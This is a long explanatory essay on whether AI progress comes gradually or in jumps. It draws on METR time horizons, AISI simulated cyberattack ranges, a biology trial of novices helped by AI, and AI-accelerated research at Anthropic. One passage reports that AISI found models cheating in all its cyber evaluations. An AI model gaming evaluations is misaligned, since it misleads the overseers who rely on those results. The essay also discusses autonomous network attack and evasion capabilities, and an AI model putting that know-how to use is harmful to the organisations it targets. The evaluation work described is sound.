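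The rise in the ratio shown in the table may be partly noise. METR fitted a separate slope to each model, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. Even with a single slope, though, the ratio would be well above 3.1, so a constant failure rate would still not fit.

METR's results for GPT-5 show why the curve is so flat. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each of six runs were a coin toss, all six would agree only 3 percent of the time. So the gap between the two horizons comes largely from differences between tasks of the same length, and a model can do some long tasks while failing at some shorter ones.

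Retrying doesn't help with a piece that is beyond the agent, which limits how many longer projects it can finish. If a third of all pieces of this length are beyond it, it will finish at most 20 percent of projects made up of four such pieces. To raise that share, developers would have to give the agent an ability it lacks. This makes a late, decisive requirement more plausible than the product rule alone would suggest, though different projects would need different abilities.

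For the same reason, an "80 percent success" horizon can mean the length at which a model has an 80 percent chance of completing either a task of average difficulty or a task picked at random. The second horizon is shorter because random picks include unusually hard tasks. Moss argues that METR's 80 percent figures are off by about a factor of ten.

METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR's existing tasks as contrived and the group of people timed on them as small and biased. Witkin also quotes METR's admission that very few of the tasks punish mistakes. Time horizons are therefore little guide to work that one error can ruin, which is the kind of work at issue in the argument over conjunctive tasks.

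### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, then comparing it with the time people needed. The assumption held over most of the range, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

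A small improvement in ability can take a system across this flat stretch and look like a leap on the chart. The leap is partly real, because the system can then do tasks ten times as long, but it doesn't require a large advance in AI. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should continue on a straight line for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, the horizon could rise sharply without unusual progress in AI. If difficulty rises more steeply there, the horizon could stall while the systems keep improving.

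One reanalysis of METR's time horizons did not dispute the exponential trend. It estimated each system's ability directly, and the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of systems' ability than of how long a task they can complete.

### Measuring progress in dollars

A pass-or-fail task doesn't measure how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, and a time horizon doesn't specify how much money the AI may spend. METR (2026) therefore proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

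METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two contributors told METR that six of their records took about 140 hours and improved speed by 9.8 percent in total. An AI model that read every submission gave a lower estimate, which METR raised because the model tends to underestimate the hours. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours for each 1 percent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

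It then ran six models, starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 and five days for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no gains that survived retesting, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster, whereas people would have made it about 4 percent faster for $10,000 at METR's rate. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would make the same gains cheaper but probably wouldn't make them larger.

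The estimates depend heavily on what human work costs. If people need $1,000 for a 1 percent gain, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers a related contest, reports that Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent of a fixed gap and the newer Claude Fable 5 closed 82 percent.

A small change in agents' costs can make the expenditure horizon jump. Suppose an agent could keep improving the program at a constant cost. At $2,600 for each 1 percent gain, people would be cheaper from the start and the horizon would be zero. If the agent's cost fell by about 8 percent, to $2,400, people would never be cheaper and the horizon would be infinite. METR acknowledges that the horizon stops being well defined once agents' returns no longer diminish faster than people's. It adds that if this were true across the most advanced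 AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. The cost of a 1 percent gain is a better guide to whether the underlying change is sudden.

An incomplete effort has value in this contest because each improvement works separately. Since January 2025, many small contributions have cut the training time by 57 percent, and none accounted for more than 8 percent. The contest's maintainer reviewed ten changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and would have accepted seven, which accounted for 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The rejected changes included tricks tuned so closely to the contest's target that they would break easily.

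METR chose the speedrun partly because progress on it had been regular, so it can't show that software projects in general progress this regularly. Even on the speedrun, contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

### When a computer can check each step

A mathematical proof is much closer to a conjunctive task, because one gap can leave the theorem unproved even if every other step is right. But if the author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step.

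In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If each line of the longer proof were an independent step that nobody checked, a system would need an error rate of about one in 25 million to have an even chance of getting the whole proof right. If a checker caught each mistake and the system could retry without losing its place, a 99 percent success rate per attempt would be enough, and each line would take about 1.01 attempts on average.

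The calculation leaves out the hardest part of the work, which is finding a route to the theorem. Easy checking removes the penalty for length, but a checker confirms only that a step follows, not that it leads towards the theorem. People also have to make sure that the formal statement matches the conjecture that mathematicians meant.

Even if a proof is unfinished, the steps the computer has checked remain correct, and some may be useful theorems in their own right or help with a later attempt. But the conjecture stays open until someone closes the last gap. Shortening the proof afterwards was a separate gain, because a shorter proof is easier for people to study.

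### What an unfinished software project is worth

Leads in software are short compared with the four-year atomic monopoly. The record for the longest time horizon on METR's chart passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, back to OpenAI and back to Anthropic between August 2025 and February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 doubled a record held by a model only two months old. A speedrun winner has even less of a lead, because every record is public and the next contributor starts from it.

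Unfinished projects are usually worth something too, but how much depends on how long it takes to find what is wrong. Suppose an AI agent attempts a project that would take a programmer 40 hours, and succeeds half the time. The programmer spends four hours checking the result and redoes the work from scratch if it is wrong. This takes the programmer 24 hours on average instead of 40. If a failed attempt still saves half the work, the average falls to 14 hours. But if the faults are hard enough to find that checking takes 20 hours, and failed attempts are useless, the average is 40 hours, so the agent saves no time.

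METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than when it is scored by automatic tests. A program that passes its tests may therefore be unfinished, and the person who has to finish it may not know what is missing.

The value also depends on whether people can use the parts separately. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run), or converted a large game to run on a different system. These projects would take a person weeks or months, and the agents completed them "not perfectly". A compiler that handles most programs is useful to the people who wrote those programs. But a new database that loses one record in twenty is useless to a bank, and a replacement for the bank's whole computer system may earn nothing until it can do everything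 essential that the old one did. If the bank can move one department at a time, it gets some of the benefit early. If it has to switch everything on the same day, all the essential parts must work at once, as in a shuttle launch, although the bank can rehearse the switch beforehand.

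## Simulated attacks on computer networks

An attacker who wants control of a company's whole computer network usually has to get past several barriers in turn. This is mostly a software task, but success depends more on completing every step than it does in most software projects, because an attempt that stops halfway does not give the attacker control. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds practice networks, called cyber ranges, where it can count the steps an AI model completes. Its results are an unusual record of how far AI systems got with one long task before any of them finished it.

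### How the tests work

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It first asked them questions in a chat, then gave them capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests a narrow set of skills. As Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), such challenges are too simple and too unlike real networks to test advanced AI, so the institute started building larger tests.

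AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its main range, The Last Ones, as a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests in which the leading models made ten attempts each, using up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

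The range was easier to attack than a real company's network because AISI built weaknesses into it, started the model inside it and had nobody defending it. Setting off alarms also had no consequences for the model, whereas in a real company an alarm might end the attack.

### From half the steps to the whole attack

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, stopped making progress early in the attack, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and GLM-5.2, a later open-weight model, both got to around step 11. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, completed 22.

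The average number of steps completed rose by five or six with each of the last two models. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also finished three times in ten, and that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times in ten in May. Steady progress on the steps therefore preceded a sudden rise in completed attacks, so anyone following the step counts would have had a few months' warning. The dispute over emergent abilities concerns the same pattern.

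The averages also suggest that the steps were not equally hard. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing at every step, and an attempt ends at the first failure. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, should then have finished about 22 percent of its attempts, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, should have finished about 46 percent. Opus 4.6 finished none and Mythos Preview finished 30 percent. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, since a model with a 22 percent chance of finishing would fail all ten about one time in twelve. But both models finished fewer attempts than predicted, as we would expect if the hardest steps came late.

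Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The limit of 100 million tokens, rather than a lack of ability, may have stopped some of them, because the model was still making progress as it approached the limit. AISI has found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so the dates of the first completions depend partly on how much compute the testers allowed. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason not to give much weight to a difference of one or two completions.

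AISI says it can't tell from its step counts whether a stalled model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't keep a long plan going. A comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 suggests that long plans were at least part of the problem. The two models did about equally well on separate hacking tasks, but GLM-5.2 kept pace in the simulated attack only as far as step 11.

Mythos Preview also solved all six of AISI's separate tasks that take experts more than eight hours. It succeeded on every attempt, with a fortieth of the token budget it had in the range. But it was unreliable on a 20-hour attack made up of connected steps. The range may require skills that the separate tasks don't test, but a model that reliably completes long tasks can evidently still struggle to link shorter steps.

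### The industrial-control range

AISI's Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is fewer than a quarter as many as The Last Ones, but Cooling Tower took longer to solve. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, half its success rate on The Last Ones.

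The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower that consists of ordinary computers, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. The difference between the two ranges probably reflects how AISI built them more than the physical equipment. It also shows that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

A simulation also leaves out much of what makes physical work slow. A model that makes a mistake in Cooling Tower can start again with a fresh copy. In a real plant, a mistake might stop a machine and alert the staff, and the attacker could not reset the plant and try again. Success in the range is therefore weak evidence that a model could succeed against a real plant. Earlier failure in the range was also weak evidence that the plant's equipment was the obstacle.

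### A range with no planted route

After April, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to follow. Its designers predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

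AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the simulation in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI built no set attack route into Zero Energy, so it could not measure failed runs against a fixed list of steps, as it could with The Last Ones.

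GPT-5.6 Sol's results on other tests gave little indication of how close this was. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, but so did Claude Mythos 5, and skill at attacking a weakly defended network with a known route is little evidence that a model can attack a better defended network without a known route.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual skills. Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85. If an attack required ten tasks in a row, a model with an 85 percent chance of succeeding at each would complete about one attempt in five.

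AISI's account also suggests a new ability. The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. But those ranges had a planted route, so models had less need to do original research. Better reliability and a new ability could both have contributed, and the published results don't separate their effects.

Once the models could solve the range, further progress made runs faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

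The test was still easier than attacking a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The network had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. The designers had also turned off one standard protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.

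Zero Energy had no defenders, so it hardly tested whether models could avoid detection. Irregular's evasion scores for the two models were almost the same, 51 and 52 percent, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. Evasion may be the last requirement AI systems meet before they can take over well-guarded networks on their own, but they do not need it to attack a company whose network nobody is monitoring.

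### What part of an attack is worth

A partly completed attack can still be useful to the attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of these attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold that people or AI agents could use later. A model that can do only the early steps may therefore be valuable to someone who can do the rest. AISI did not measure how much its models would help a human attacker, so its completion rates leave out this value.

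A model that rarely completes an attack can still be valuable if failed attempts are cheap. A full-budget run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, a model that finished one attempt in ten would cost about $850 per completed attack. An expert who took 20 hours would cost $3,000 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for its speedrun. This advantage depends on being able to retry after a failure, which the range allowed. If a company notices the first failure and fixes the weakness, the other nine attempts may be worth nothing.

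The NCSC's November statement is the best evidence so far of what AI has changed outside the tests. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the rise in AI-driven attacks began in September and that attackers were using software made for legitimate security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

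These attackers gained from automating work that people already knew how to do, without needing an AI that could take over a hardened network. Christiano's view predicts this effect for systems that are useful before they are complete. The change was still abrupt by ordinary standards, since the agency went from seeing occasional cases to a marked rise within about three months. Price and availability may explain this better than any single advance in the models' ability, because cheap models and ready-made software made existing methods worth using on many more targets.

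The effect of the jump in Zero Energy is also more gradual across many targets. Real networks vary widely in how well people maintain them, so steadily improving models can break into a growing share of them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He also said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. The change may still be sudden for a single well-run company, whose defences could be good enough against one model and inadequate against the next.

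Partial ability helps defenders differently, because they can repair one weakness immediately without finding the others, and the repair keeps its value. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* lists several such uses, including finding network setup mistakes, sorting alerts and blocking suspicious activity. When an attack has only one possible route, blocking any one step stops it.

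That advantage shrinks when there are many routes, because an attacker needs only one that works, while the defenders have to close them all. The defenders may not know every route, either. In Zero Energy, the models found routes that its designers had not planned. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. Partial automation favours whichever side can use an unreliable system safely, and a company that lets an AI agent shut down parts of its own network has more to lose from a mistake than an attacker does.

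### How long the lead lasts

Other developers' models soon completed The Last Ones too. GPT-5.5 did so within about a month of Mythos Preview. In July, about three months after the first success, British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished one attempt in ten, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The newest version of Mythos Preview had a much higher success rate. Moonshot later released Kimi K3 for anyone to run.

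In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Rivals don't need their own supply of a raw material like uranium, and anyone can copy a published model. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how far ahead of other companies' models those models are. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to those of the Astra models during 2027.

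This lead is the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can run an equally capable model without safeguards. The NCSC wants organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, which is feasible for much ordinary software. But ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* notes that energy companies still have old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, and that older industrial equipment can be difficult to update. Physical equipment may therefore slow the defence more than it hinders the attack. Six months is ample time to install an update, but it may be far too short to replace a power station's control system.

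## Beginners doing laboratory biology with AI help

A model can attack a simulated network on its own, but in a biology laboratory it can usually only advise a person who does the physical work. Governments and AI companies worry that this advice could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. By 2025 AI models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial that summer to find out whether the models also helped beginners do laboratory work.

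### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. One group of 76 could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. Both groups then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks.

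The participants attempted five tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions or teaching, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Before the participants started, the researchers chose success at all three "core" tasks as the main outcome. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that someone who fails any one of the three cannot make a virus. The results for single tasks measured partial success.

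| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks and slightly worse on the main outcome, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. This difference became significant when the researchers counted only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions. But they tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one borderline result is only modest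 evidence.

### Why the stages and the whole disagree

The tasks were not independent, although Active Site's summary attributes the low completion rate to the product rule. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who produced it had passed two of the core tasks. If skill at assembling DNA were unrelated to these, about two people in each group would have completed all three. Four people in one group and five in the other did, so people who did well at one hard task tended to do well at another.

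The main outcome therefore depends on whether the same people succeeded at both hard tasks. In the AI group, 22 people assembled the DNA or produced the virus, and four of them did both. In the internet group, 18 people did at least one and five did both. AI may have helped more people through a single hard task without helping anyone through the whole sequence. The difference could also be chance, since the result would reverse if two more people in the AI group had done both.

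A trial with few completions also has little power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, and recruited enough people for a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. Only five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group would have needed 13 completions for the difference to be significant by the trial's own test. If AI had raised the completion rate from 7 to 12 percent, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the increase. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chance of completing the sequence by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

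After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. It suggested that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. So the AI models of mid-2025 probably helped a little, and are unlikely to have tripled a beginner's chances.

Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them, falling behind only at the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary counts 16 out of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a participant who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. Some of the early steps only required people to begin a task or request materials. Still, the step counts capture partial progress that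 the completion rates miss, as they did in AISI's network tests.

### What the written tests measure

The small effect surprised many experts because AI models had done so well on written tests. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

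AI also helps beginners on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts also took, beginners with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. But according to the commentary *Novice Uplift?*, beginners' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so even those with AI got most answers wrong. The models often scored higher alone than beginners did with their help, so the beginners were not getting the models' best answers.

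Some of the gap between written tests and laboratory work comes from how the tests are written. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder version of a widely used test of biology research, asks for open-ended answers and requires models to work from files or find information themselves. Models were 26 to 46 percent less accurate on it than on the older version. Testing models on real equipment widens the gap further. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study in which AI systems designed and ran microscopy experiments. Models that answered questions about the field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

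Righetti points out that a trial can also underestimate a model, because the results depend partly on how well people use it, and the participants may have been slow to learn how. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded a picture of their work, though the models could interpret images. But neither heavier use of AI nor uploading more pictures predicted success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

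### What a text model does not supply

A written plan leaves out much of what an experiment requires. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners used one of two AI models to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. It warns that the trial did not test hands-on skill, access to materials or equipment, or whether the plans would have worked.

The Active Site trial tested only some of these requirements. Participants did the work with their own hands, but the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. The researchers also kept the tasks separate, so that someone who failed to assemble the DNA could still use a supplied version to produce the virus. In a real project, a failure at one stage would leave nothing to work with at the next. The completion rates are therefore weak evidence about whether a beginner could set up a laboratory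 or carry a project from start to finish.

Lab work also involves waiting, which better advice can shorten but not remove. Cells take days to multiply, and participants waited up to a day to learn whether their DNA was correct. Of the roughly 53 days available, it took 31 for half of the AI group to succeed at growing cells, and 45 for half of the internet group. AI therefore gave people about two more weeks to produce the virus, which may be why more of them managed it.

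### Whether hand skill was the bottleneck

Many people interpreted the trial as evidence that beginners are limited by hand skill, which comes from practice and is hard to put into words. The participants' experience fits this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Over the eight weeks, AI users also became less confident that AI was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. If hand skill is the bottleneck, better models will add little until they can demonstrate the work or robots can do it, and each new person will have to learn the skill separately.

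But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants succeeded, and AI seems to have helped most with this task. Compared with the internet group, the AI group did worst at assembling DNA, which begins with a planning step done entirely on a computer.

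*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked more closely at that task and found that more people in the AI group failed because of a bad plan than because of bad laboratory work. The models had often given them incorrect advice. The original analysis recorded that 60 people in the group requested materials, 56 chose the right ones and only 12 succeeded, which suggested that laboratory work had caused most of the failures. But many people had requested several alternatives, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

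The 41 percent success rate may be too optimistic, because people who noticed that a plan was wrong may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If everyone who requested materials had used a good plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. But only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, so even perfect DNA assembly could not have raised completions above 14 of 77, or 18 percent, unless the time it saved had helped people with the other tasks.

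Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and answer badly worded questions better. This suggests a new trial would find a larger effect, but a correct answer in a replayed conversation doesn't show that a beginner would act on it successfully. Tests of planning have a similar limit. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) checks models' plans in a simulator that reports only the first error serious enough to stop an experiment, so it cannot show whether the later steps would have worked.

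The trial supports the second explanation for DNA assembly, where bad advice was probably the largest cause of failure. It is weaker evidence that manual skill doesn't matter, since most people with a workable plan still failed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The result for growing cells supports this for one basic skill, but the trial didn't test people who had to work without its equipment.

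These explanations imply different speeds of change. Success at a stage that depends mainly on advice could rise quickly, because developers can correct bad advice in a new model that reaches all its users at once. Hand skill spreads more slowly, one person at a time. If a task needs both, a better model may produce a noticeable jump in completions and then little further progress.

### Later and smaller trials

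Other laboratory trials have been too small to show whether AI helps, or have been reported in too little detail. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025. An eight-person trial by Anthropic found no evidence that AI helped, and a ten-person pilot found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives more encouraging results for beginners. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, beginners with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, and AISI's internal studies found that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. The second finding is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because some beginners in the Active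 Site trial succeeded at hard tasks without AI.

Forecasters expect slow improvement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records, to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts, 30 and 40 percent, were furthest off. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of an AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since they made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to bad advice on points that newer models get right.

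The forecasters also expected other requirements to limit the danger. They put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage at about 0.3 percent. Their median estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7 percent, on the assumption that a future trial would find that AI raised beginners' success rate fivefold, from 5 percent to 25 percent.

It is also hard to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months. In November 2026, Reflection was still at an early stage of its own laboratory trials with more capable models.

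Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI help for experienced biologists. They have the manual skills and are more likely to notice bad advice, so an incomplete system could help them more than it helps beginners. Righetti warns that such a trial would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

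## AI research inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

There is far more evidence about whether and how much AI helps experienced AI researchers than experienced biologists, because AI researchers use it every day and their employers track the results. A researcher at an AI company thinks of a change that might improve a model, writes code to test it, runs the experiment on the company's chips, interprets the result and decides whether the change goes into the next model. Almost all of this happens on computers, and AI can do some of the steps while a person does the rest.

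AI research is also the most important case in the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expected AI to double the pace of AI research perhaps a year before that pace became explosive. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

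According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR at length, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself. It also interviewed about 15 people. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

In exchange for this access, Anthropic could delete any non-public information before METR published. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the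 speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

The public therefore has METR's conclusions but only some of the reasons for them. METR acknowledged that people have to rely on its judgement more than they should, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### How much faster progress has become

METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

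METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic reported with its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend. A company's release schedule can therefore make steady acceleration look like a step.

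According to Bot Mutiny, other choices in the analysis give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR also warned that the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Two weeks later, METR's new tests found weaker progress on open-ended work. But the index has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world effects have grown.

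### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

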